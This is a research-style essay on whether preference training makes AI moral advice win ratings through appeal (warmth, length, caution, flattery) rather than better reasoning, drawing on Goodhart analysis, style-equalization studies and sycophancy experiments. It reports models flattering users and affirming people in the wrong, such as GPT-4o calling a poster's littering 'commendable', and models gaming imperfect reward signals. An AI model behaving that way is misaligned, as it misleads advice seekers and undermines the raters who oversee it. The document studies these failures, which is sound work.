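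Moral quality here means how much raters' choices depend on whether the advice is right. Appeal covers features they like for other reasons, such as length, warmth, balance and the avoidance of controversy. The two can overlap. Warmth can help a distressed person take in hard advice, and an even-handed survey is the right reply to a dilemma that really is balanced. A feature therefore counts as appeal only to the extent that raters reward it more than its contribution to the advice justifies.

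Lambert gives two example replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells them to practice, sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then recommends one practice run and some rest. The practical advice is nearly the same, so a rater who preferred the warm reply would mostly be responding to its manner.

Whether training on such a mixture improves the advice depends on how quality and appeal are related. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four varieties of Goodhart effect: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. In the examples below, warmth stands for appeal in general, and β is 0.1.

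In the mildest case, warmth and quality are independent in the starting model's answers, half of which are good and half warm. Raters choose a good answer over a poor one 55% of the time when both are equally warm, and a warm answer over a plain one 60% of the time when both are equally good. Training raises the share of good answers to 88% and the share of warm answers to 98%. Less than a third of the increase in reward comes from better advice.

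This is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is seldom the best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how far quality falls short of the reward when quality and the rest of the reward are independent and normally distributed. If the rest has twice the variance of quality, each additional point of reward brings on average a third of a point of quality.

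On those assumptions, quality never falls, however hard developers push for higher ratings. An approval explanation of this kind would be quite harmless, because the advice would have improved even though the ratings exaggerated how good it was. But this depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors in a measure are extreme often enough, a higher score can go with lower quality among the highest-scoring options.

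Training a model to write more warmly can leave the quality of its answers unchanged, even if warmth and quality were correlated in the starting model, a problem known as causal Goodhart. Suppose raters respond only to warmth, and 60% of the starting model's warm answers are good, compared with 40% of its plain ones, perhaps because people who think hard about somebody's problem also tend to write kindly. But if training only selected warm answers from those the model already wrote, the share of good answers would rise from 50% to about 60%, even though no rater had noticed quality.

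But a neural network can also learn to add a kind opening to its answers without otherwise changing them. The share of warm answers then rises to 98% while the share of good answers stays at 50%. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades without teaching anything more. Gao and colleagues give a similar example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length.

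Extremal Goodhart makes the advice worse. Suppose warmth is measured from 0 to 10, and each point up to 5 adds a point of quality because the reader feels understood and keeps reading. Each point beyond 5 removes one, because comfort takes the place of the verdict. If the reward model has seen only answers with a warmth between 1 and 4, it may learn that warmer is always better. It then gives an answer with a warmth of 8 a score of 8, though its quality is only 2. Training improves the advice at first, then makes it worse while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart.

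The letter about the sister raises a related problem, because the right answer is unwelcome and so the good answer is not the warm one. With the same preferences as before, quality adds 0.20 to the reward of the candid answer, and warmth adds 0.41 to the reward of the gentle one. The gentle answer wins about 55% of comparisons, and training raises its share of answers from 50% to about 89%. Good advice therefore falls to 11% of answers, even though raters value quality and the reward model contains no error. This resembles the kind of extremal Goodhart in which the measure and the goal are related differently in different regions, but here the letter brings the model into the bad region without any extreme optimization.

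So preference training could improve a model's advice on most dilemmas but worsen it on those where someone needs to hear that they are wrong. An average rating over many letters would hide the decline, especially if the researchers chose dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and works against the measure, such as an assistant that deliberately writes to manipulate its raters. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for that. The approval explanation does not need such an agent, because reweighting answers by their reward produces the same habit even in a model that has no information about being rated.

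### From training raters to study participants

A manner that training raters like will help a model in a blind study only if the study's participants like it too. There is good reason to expect this, because the two groups are similar. Lodoen and Orchard describe training raters as typically crowdsourced workers, and many participants in the moral-advice studies are also paid to answer questions online. Both groups read short texts about a stranger's problem, often quickly. They can see within seconds that an answer is kind, thorough and balanced, but it takes longer to notice that the answer leaves out someone affected, such as the other applicants for a job.

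The way developers choose raters may also help explain why study participants like the same manner that raters do. OpenAI favored raters who agreed with one another, which would filter out unusual tastes and leave common ones that participants are more likely to share. Manner also transfers between subjects more easily than moral knowledge, such as what a good friend owes a bad one. A reward model that has learned to score sympathetic openings highly on questions about presentations and insomnia can do the same for a reply about infidelity, even if raters judged hardly any moral dilemmas.

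Training raters also differ from study participants. Lodoen and Orchard cite early figures in which about half of OpenAI's crowd workers were from the Philippines or Bangladesh. Most study participants were American or British, and people in these four countries may differ in how direct they like an adviser to be. Training raters also follow instructions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while the studies mostly ask participants for their own impression of which advice is more useful or which writer seems more trustworthy.

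The most important difference between training raters and study participants is that training raters often judge answers to their own requests, while most participants judge answers to someone else's. Training raters may have written the request themselves, and ChatGPT sometimes asks ordinary users to choose between two replies in their own conversations. Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI trains on those choices. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training on the judgments of people who wrote the requests makes models more sycophantic, because these people often believe the mistake in their request and prefer the answer that agrees with them. They also note that a rater may prefer a supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, and third-party raters could have the same preference.

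The transfer argument is therefore stronger for warmth, length and balance than for flattery. The transfer also need not be complete. If the reward gap favoring the gentle answer were half as large for study participants as for the training raters, participants would choose that answer about 55% of the time. A model that nearly always gave gentle answers would then win about 55% of comparisons with a writer who never did, which is close to the results against Appiah.

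### Predictions that separate the explanations

The approval explanation has three rivals: the AI's advice is better, the model acquired its manner before feedback training, or the human advice it is compared with is weak. The four explanations make different predictions, though some tests separate only two of them.

1. **Ratings should rise at the preference-training stage.** The preference-trained checkpoint should score clearly higher than the SFT checkpoint of the same model. If the manner came from pre-training or SFT, the two should score about the same. A rise would not rule out better advice.
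2. **The lead should shrink when the manner is equal.** An editor could rewrite the model's advice in the columnist's style, or the columnist's in the model's, without changing the recommendations or the reasons. If raters are responding to the quality of the reasoning, the lead should survive the rewriting.
3. **Raters should choose the pleasing answer over the right one when they conflict.** The model's answers should follow the same pattern, and do so more after preference training than before. If raters mainly notice quality, they should prefer the correction, and training should make the model more willing to give it.
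4. **Advice seekers should favor the model more than third-party raters do.** This applies mainly to agreement and reassurance. If the advice is simply better, there is no reason for the lead to depend on whether the rater has something to lose.
5. **Harder optimization should eventually raise approval without raising quality.** In the regressional case quality keeps improving more slowly than the ratings, while in the causal and extremal cases it stalls or falls. Testing this requires a measure of moral quality that does not rely on the same raters.
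6. **Training on different raters should produce a different adviser.** A model trained on the choices of people who like blunt verdicts should become blunt, and should lose ground among people who want comfort. A lead based on better reasoning should depend much less on who did the rating.
7. **Human writers should catch up if they also write for votes.** Researchers could pay columnists for each rater who chooses their reply and show them which replies win. If appeal explains the lead, the columnists should close the gap without changing their recommendations. If the human advice lost because its substance was weak, they would have to give better advice to catch up.

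## Separating wording from moral content

Researchers can test whether raters reward GPT-4's wording or its content without access to OpenAI's training. They need the advice, an editor to rewrite the human and GPT-4 answers in the same style, and a new group of raters.

If raters still prefer GPT-4's advice to human writers' after the editing, they were responding to the content. That would count against the idea that they prefer GPT-4 for its charm, but it wouldn't refute the approval explanation, because the people who rate responses during training also favor certain verdicts, and a model can learn those too. If the preference disappears, the wording produced it, and the next question is where the model learned that wording.

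### The dispute over the student answers

In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the philosophy students'. Even GPT-4's shortest answer, at 331 characters, was longer than the average student's. The researchers had told GPT-4 to answer as directly as possible in at most 600 characters, because it wrote far more without a limit. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers, deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", and varied the line spacing to make the difference in length less obvious. Bad grammar therefore can't explain the students' lower ratings, but other features of their wording might.

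One pair of answers concerns a man who robs a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. Both answers call the act wrong and mention the harm to the victim and the robber's addiction. The student writes that the robber hurt an innocent man, whether or not he pulled the trigger, while GPT-4 writes that he violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". The ratings can't show whether a rater who prefers GPT-4's answer is impressed by the vocabulary or thinks that naming a right better explains why a threat is wrong even if nobody fires.

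In November 2025, Warren, Nichols and colleagues replied in Scientific Reports, the journal that had published the original study. They put their conclusion in the title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, summarize it more cautiously. On their account, specialized language and advanced psycholinguistic features can predispose people to see a machine as morally superior. (Psycholinguistic features are properties such as how rare or abstract the words are.)

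The original material has only ten pairs of texts, and anything GPT-4 does regularly that the students don't, such as using rarer words or giving better reasons, appears on the same side of nearly every pair. This makes the effects of wording and reasoning on the ratings hard to separate. Measuring the wording of these texts can show that style might explain the ratings, but to show that it does, researchers would need new versions that change the wording and keep the reasons.

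Aharoni and Nahmias, two members of the original team, published a reply in the same journal. The two sides may largely agree that wording matters. The original paper had already called for a replication that matched features such as length more closely, and Liew and colleagues cite the reply as suggesting that sophisticated language affects how intelligent a model seems. That would fit the ratings, in which GPT-4's largest lead over the students was on intelligence.

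People who think a model is intelligent might also assume it is moral, which psychologists call a halo effect. Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a model about moral dilemmas. Those who found such models more intelligent or likeable also thought them more moral. The links were small, though, and the survey can't show which impression came first.

### Making the model write like the human

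The simplest way to equalize style is to put an instruction or an example in the prompt. The Wharton team used one of Appiah's replies as an example. But the reply also shows how he builds an argument, so it may have changed GPT-4's reasoning along with its tone. GPT-4 may also have imitated his style stiffly. If raters marked its advice down for that, the comparison would understate the quality of its reasoning.

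Length limits can also change the moral content. An instruction to answer directly in 600 characters may remove reservations and second thoughts, which can be part of that content. But length alone does not explain a wide lead, because GPT-4 kept its lead over the advice columnists when Howe and colleagues made its replies as short as the columnists' replies.

### Rewriting the answers

Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 "humanize" the answers of davinci-002, the older of their two models, by shortening them, adding typos and imitating human examples. The new versions matched the human answers in length and number of typos. Another 77 participants judged them and had no clear preference (d = 0.1) on dilemmas about harming someone personally, where earlier raters had leaned toward the models.

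Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably influences how acceptable a moral judgment seems, but the evidence is thin. The preference for davinci-002's original answers was not statistically significant to begin with, and the significant comparison also included davinci-003, whose answers nobody had humanized. Among the original answers, length, typos and use of the first person did not predict agreement. Shortening an answer can also remove some of its reasons.

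The rewriting should, if anything, have helped the model, because it made the answers harder to recognize as a machine's, and participants tended to agree more with answers they attributed to people. If the model did worse anyway, the rewriting probably removed something raters valued, though that could have been either good prose or good reasons.

A fuller design would put every answer in every style. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, does this for pairs of a better and a worse answer (described in *Patterning in Practice*, 2026). A language model rewrites each detailed, formatted answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. The test then pairs each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one, making nine pairings. In the hard pairings, the worse answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that relies on length or formatting gets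 them wrong.

The equivalent for moral advice would be four texts, with GPT-4's recommendations and reasons written in both its own style and the columnist's, and the columnist's recommendations and reasons written in the same two styles. Researchers could then isolate the effect of content by comparing texts in the same style, and the effect of style by comparing texts with the same content.

However, if GPT-4 does the rewriting, both answers will take on its style and possibly some of its reasoning. A model that polishes a student's paragraph can easily add a missing step in the argument. The AI's lead in the ratings would then disappear because the student's reasons had improved, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that raters had been rewarding style.

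Rewriting an answer to change only its wording can easily change its content too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, gives an example in which the basic answer lists three benefits of regular exercise. The version meant only to be longer adds jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. Using a human editor would keep out the model's style, but the editor might also add reasons. One safeguard is to show each version to readers who haven't seen the other, ask them to list its verdict and reasons, and keep only the pairs whose lists match.

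Even with a careful rewrite, a study needs many ratings. If GPT-4's reward in the Bradley-Terry formula were 0.3 higher than the human writer's, with 0.2 from style and 0.1 from content, GPT-4 would win about 57% of comparisons between the original texts and 52.5% after the rewrite. An 80% chance of distinguishing 52.5% from an even split would require about 3,100 independent comparisons. Participants in the blind part of the main Wharton experiment made 1,060. A study of that size would often fail to detect the remaining lead.

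The reverse experiment keeps the recommendation the same and changes the reasons. In the third study of *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), a model gave advice on everyday dilemmas with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Participants found advice with good reasons no more persuasive than advice without reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. This fits the results of Kilov and colleagues, whose raters penalized answers that missed the point but did not favor philosophers' answers.

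Perhaps raters notice bad content but don't reward excellent content. If so, they would often choose between two acceptable answers based on wording. But being persuaded by an answer is different from rating it highly. People may also already know the reasons for and against a small everyday sacrifice, so hearing them again has no effect.

### Adjusting for length and format

With enough votes, researchers can leave the texts alone and adjust for style afterward. Most of the votes come from arenas, public websites where users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

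P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γ1Δ1 + γ2Δ2 + …)))

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and its γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 19% after adjusting for other formatting and to 11% after also adjusting for length and language, because long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. Longer answers had 8.3% higher odds of winning, and answers with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. These effects are small, since an answer with 16.8% higher odds wins about 54% of the time instead of 50%.

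If these associations were causal and also held for moral advice, an answer one standard deviation ahead in both length and vocabulary would win about 56% of comparisons, close to GPT-4's 57% against the students. So surface features could produce a lead that large, but the French votes cover all kinds of requests and can't show that these features produced GPT-4's.

Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places. But Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no sign that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing both. Arena.ai, another arena, has shown an adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Its adjustment covers length, headings, list items and bold text.

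The adjustment can remove too much, because a longer answer may be more complete. It can also remove too little, because neither arena's formula has a term for kindness, tact or a fair hearing for the other side, which are the features in dispute in moral advice. Any votes gained through these features therefore count toward the model's strength. The method also needs far more texts than the moral-advice studies have, since most use between ten and sixty dilemmas.

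Reward models are more directly relevant to training. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), researchers have found links between reward and response length, independent of content quality, since the earliest work on RLHF.

Reward models do not always strongly favor longer answers, and they can favor shorter ones. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 requests. It picked the longest 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and its choices were only 7.5% longer on average than the answers it rejected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a language model to make solutions to school math problems at least two to three times longer without changing the final answer. An older reward model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose, but only about half the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct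 solution was concise. One of them picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose.

People do not always prefer the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a set of arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that picks the longer answer in these cases has learned a cruder preference than the voters have. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of simply suppressing length made reward models worse at predicting people's choices. On requests where people favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

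### The same verdict in two manners

In an invented letter, a woman and her brother share the care of their father, who has had a stroke. She has an offer of a year's work abroad and asks whether it would be wrong to take it.

> Plain version: Don't accept the job until you have talked to your brother. If you go, all of your father's care falls to him, and he should have a say in that. If he can't manage alone, pay for help or turn the job down.

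> Tactful version: A year abroad is a real opportunity, and wanting it doesn't make you a bad daughter. But please don't accept the job until you have talked to your brother. If you go, all of your father's care falls to him, and he should have a say in that. If he can't manage alone, pay for help or turn the job down.

The verdict, the reason for it and the practical steps are identical. The word "please" affects only the manner. The opening sentence is harder to classify because it is kind but also claims that the woman would lose something by staying and that she isn't at fault for wanting to go. Both claims are moral content, and either could be false. If she had already left her brother to cope alone for three years, the reassurance might be a mistake.

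Suppose 60% of raters prefer the tactful version to the plain one. They may like its warmth, or they may think the plain version ignored her side. Testing two more versions against the plain one would help distinguish these explanations. One makes the tactful version's claims coldly: "The job has value, and wanting it is not a fault." The other opens with kindness that would suit any letter: "Thank you for writing. Questions about family can be some of the hardest we face." If 60% also prefer the version with the generic opening, raters are rewarding warmth or length. If 60% prefer the cold version, they are rewarding the recognition of what she would give up.

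Even warmth can arguably count as substance. Advice is for a particular person, and if the first line makes that person too defensive to keep reading, the advice has failed, however sound the reasoning. Equalizing the tone would then remove part of what made the answer good. But what the woman owes her brother does not depend on how gently somebody tells her. Third-party raters are also not the ones being advised, so their preference for a gentle tone is at best a guess about how she would react.

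An experiment could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could randomly assign people facing such a decision to read one of the two versions, then ask later whether they had understood the advice and talked to the brother. If the tactful version led more people to do so, it deserved at least some of its extra votes. If it made no difference, the case for counting those votes as a judgment of quality would be much weaker.

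Aharoni and colleagues also doubt that style and content separate cleanly, because people use cues such as word choice to infer what a message means and how good it is. They suggest avoiding language, for instance by collecting moral responses as illustrations. That might work for an armed robbery, but advice to consult a brother before accepting a job seems harder to draw.

### Where the wording came from

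Even if a careful experiment showed that most of GPT-4's lead came from its wording, the approval explanation would still need evidence that preference training produced that wording. The source probably differs by feature. Correct grammar and a large vocabulary are common in the edited text that a base model learns to predict. A tidy layout, with a verdict followed by reasons, could come from the example answers in SFT.

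There is better evidence that preference training affects length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites findings that models' answers grow systematically longer than the SFT model's as preference training continues. But GPT-4 still led when Howe and colleagues equalized length.

Preference training can also shape content. If raters dislike unpopular verdicts, a model can learn to avoid them, as Garcia and colleagues suspect davinci-003 did. Rewriting such a model's answers in a plainer style would not change its verdicts, so the model could keep its lead in the ratings. A researcher might then conclude that raters had recognized better reasoning when they had only agreed with the verdicts.

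How a model learned its wording matters less to someone who only wants to know whether highly rated advice is good. Raters who mistake fluent prose for sound judgment will do so whether the model learned to write fluently from newspapers or from other raters' choices.

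## What raters reward when approval and correctness conflict

Preference training can teach a model to please people instead of advising them well only if raters sometimes prefer a more pleasing answer to a better one. Most requests can't test this, because kind advice is often also sound. The useful tests are cases where the advice seeker has behaved badly and sound advice requires telling them so.

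To study such cases, researchers need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on whether the advice seeker liked the answer. They have mostly used the verdict of an online crowd or labels that a language model assigned by following written rules. Neither can settle a moral question, since both crowds and language models can be wrong about who owed whom an apology.

### Telling people they were right

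Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people did. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline, so the 49% is apparently a gap in percentage points. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the human answers came from professional columnists and the most upvoted replies on Reddit.

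A harder test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit dilemmas and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's conduct. Nobody told them that the community had sided against the poster. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up either to take their side or not to.

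Endorsement made participants surer that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and by 25% in the live conversations. It also made them less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the dilemmas and by 10% in the conversations. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

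Participants still rated the endorsing replies higher in quality, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined dilemmas and by 0.46 in the live conversations, or roughly 9% to 15%. They also trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. People therefore modestly reward a reply that takes their side against the crowd's verdict.

Tone affected the ratings less than the verdict did. In the first experiment, half of the replies were friendly and humanlike and half were machine-like, but their quality ratings did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against the version of the approval explanation in which models win people over mainly by sounding warm.

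Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), calling sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". This applies the approval explanation to flattery. The study's experiments support half of that explanation, that users reward flattery, but the researchers did not train a model on those rewards to see what it would learn.

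Meng also objected that highly rated comments and expert replies may not represent how people advise one another in real life, where they also flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is right. They had used people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider, and judgments from paid crowdworkers gave similar results. They left open whether a friend's advice would differ more or less from the models' advice.

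### Liking flattery and disliking criticism

The experiments in Science compared endorsement with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, and Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The higher ratings could therefore come from people liking flattery, disliking criticism, or both.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found signs of this dislike. Nearly 400 people each used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policies such as a four-day workweek or to get feedback on an email. The default version had no special instructions, another was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly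 above the default.

The ratings had little to do with how reliable the models were. When a simulated user kept challenging their answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But the default already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on another test, so its ratings may already have included most of the benefit of flattery. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could also have been too small to detect a slight gain.

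A comparison with a neutral adviser does show that many people like affirmation itself. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which version they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say their choice was the most objective.

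In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on recognizing the person's strengths (d = 0.73), but not significantly higher on practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). Advice seekers seem to value affirmation mostly as comfort. Answers about which advice is more useful, as in the Wharton study, should therefore be less affected by flattery than answers about which adviser someone would like to keep talking to. Flattery can still affect judgments of usefulness, though, because people who used the sycophantic version for three weeks also found those conversations more helpful.

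Ibrahim and colleagues also found, with another 1,099 participants, that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Part of the effect in the Science experiments may therefore be the benefit of hearing criticism, which made people more willing to apologize, as well as the harm of flattery.

### What the preference data reward

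Users' tastes affect a model's training only through the choices that developers record. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, looked for flattery in those records. They had built a test, ELEPHANT, that checks advice for ways of protecting a person's self-image. Averaged over eight models, 76% of replies to personal questions offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human replies. The models used indirect language, such as hedging or presenting instructions as suggestions, in 87% of replies, and humans in 20%. The models accepted the person's framing of the problem 90% of the time, and humans 60%.

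*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks these scores across training stages. *ELEPHANT* applies them to the training data, comparing the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the person's framing or to suggest coping with a problem instead of changing it.

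Raters rewarded two features of how advice sounds, but the two features of what it recommends made no difference. This could mean that raters approve of a gentle manner whether or not the advice is correct, or that they think gentle advice is better advice. ELEPHANT can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't test whether the validation was deserved. Two thirds of the requests came from PRISM, a dataset whose participants rated answers to their own messages, so the result mostly describes what advice seekers like.

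In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement. They used a language model to extract the claims in each request and label them, for example as valid, contested or invalid. The same model scored each answer's agreeableness from 0, for strongly challenging the user's claim, to 6, for explicitly validating it. The model matched the majority verdict of three human graders on 92% of 299 sampled answers.

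The main measure is a margin, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The two answers tied in the remaining pairs. A margin of zero would mean that raters were indifferent to agreement or that their preferences canceled out.

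The table shows the margins in percentage points. Moral claims here include claims about relationships but not claims that rest on faith or personal values, which have their own category.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers told to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
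| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website, judging answers to their own requests | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the idea that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. The crowdworkers' choices support this conclusion, because they preferred agreement by a much smaller margin for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, as one would expect if raters notice whether agreement is deserved.

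But a weak preference in the data can still produce a strong habit in the model. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Under the idealized training formula with β = 0.1, a model that initially gave the more agreeable answer half the time would give it about 97% of the time after training on either of the first two datasets, and about 73% after training on the third. This calculation assumes that answers differ only in agreeableness, so real effects would be smaller or at least messier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these human choices, but they ran a separate training experiment with AI graders.

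The choice of raters seems to matter most when the user is morally in the wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters, who made the invalid claims themselves, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The crowdworkers, who only pretended to have written the requests, favored it by 3.4 points. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an arena voter picks a personal favorite, while an annotator in a project about values may judge more carefully.

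The datasets also differ in the requests and in the models that wrote the answers, so the raters' role may not explain the whole gap. Chatbot Arena contains many more users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement. Among its users who made invalid claims of any kind but seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5, so they slightly preferred being challenged. Some of the categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, too few to distinguish +3.4 or −2.3 from zero. When other language models regraded the pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was. But all three graders found a positive overall margin in every dataset.

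Raters also objected to undeserved criticism. Only the rejected answer challenged the user inappropriately in 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%. This 4.1-point gap is about twice the 2.0-point gap in favor of inappropriate agreement. A model trained on such choices would learn to avoid contradicting people, partly because contradicting them is often a mistake.

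### The advice seeker and the bystander

Most raters in the moral-advice studies were judging advice given to someone else, so any flattery in it wasn't aimed at them. This limits how much of the models' success sycophancy can explain.

A Reddit poster in the ELEPHANT study had left bags of trash hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. GPT-4o replied that the poster was not in the wrong and called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. The poster would probably have preferred GPT-4o's answer, but the Reddit community, which consists of bystanders with no reason to want the poster excused, had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

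Third-party raters should rate a model lower when it excuses people whom bystanders blame. Suppose these raters prefer a model's sound answers to a columnist's 60% of the time, but prefer its unwarranted excuses only 30% of the time. If one letter in five comes from someone in the wrong, and the model excuses half of those people, its overall win rate is 57%. Sycophancy lowers the model's win rate by three points in this example, so something else must explain its lead.

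For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues had 877 people read other people's conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbot. Their answers separated sycophancy into three parts. Readers saw a chatbot less favorably the more obsequious it seemed, for instance if it showed "excessive flattery". They thought better of chatbots that seemed enthusiastic about the conversation, and uncritical agreement had mixed associations. These are correlations, so a reader who already disliked a chatbot may have been quicker to call it a flatterer.

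GPT-4 also came out ahead of the philosophy students, in a study where there was no advice seeker to flatter.

However, imagining oneself as the advice seeker may be enough to make a rater favor the reply that takes the advice seeker's side. Terwiesch and Meincke asked their raters to imagine facing the dilemma themselves, and participants in the first two experiments in Science did much the same. Those participants had no real conflict at stake, yet endorsement raised their quality ratings by more (0.64 and 0.90 points) than it did for people discussing their own lives (0.46). The replies and the format also differed, so this doesn't show that flattery works better when the conflict is imagined.

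Flattery may also do little to lower a model's ratings in the moral-advice studies, because columnists usually print dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and few of the letter writers deserve a rebuke. If so, the ratings are almost no evidence of how the model treats someone who is plainly in the wrong.

GPT-4o, which scored slightly above Appiah in the largest rating study, is prone to that failure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models on about 3,300 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement, and GPT-4o gave it in response to about 28% of them. The rate was about 5% for GPT-5.2 and about 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus, although another Claude model wrote the messages, which may have made them easier for Opus. Third-party ratings of these three models' replies to the same letters would help show whether bystanders reward sycophancy, punish it or fail to notice it.

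### Advice that offends nobody

A model trained for approval could please third-party raters without siding with the advice seeker. It could give balanced, cautious advice that covers everyone's point of view, avoids verdicts many people would reject, and phrases recommendations as suggestions. Bystanders would find little to object to in such advice.

A cautious answer can win comparisons even if nobody thinks it is especially wise. Suppose raters are evenly divided on a dilemma, a columnist takes one side, and a model surveys both. Suppose also that raters who agree with the columnist choose the model's answer 40% of the time, and raters who disagree with the columnist choose it 80% of the time. The model then wins 60% of comparisons. If nine in ten raters agree with the columnist, it wins only 44%. Caution should therefore gain votes on divisive dilemmas and lose them on clear ones.

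The Wharton results fit this loosely. GPT-4 led slightly overall, but it lost support on the few letters that Appiah answered with clear instructions, such as the one about beach gear. The advice-column study also fits, since its participants found GPT-4's replies more balanced than the columnists', though some of that balance may have been warranted.

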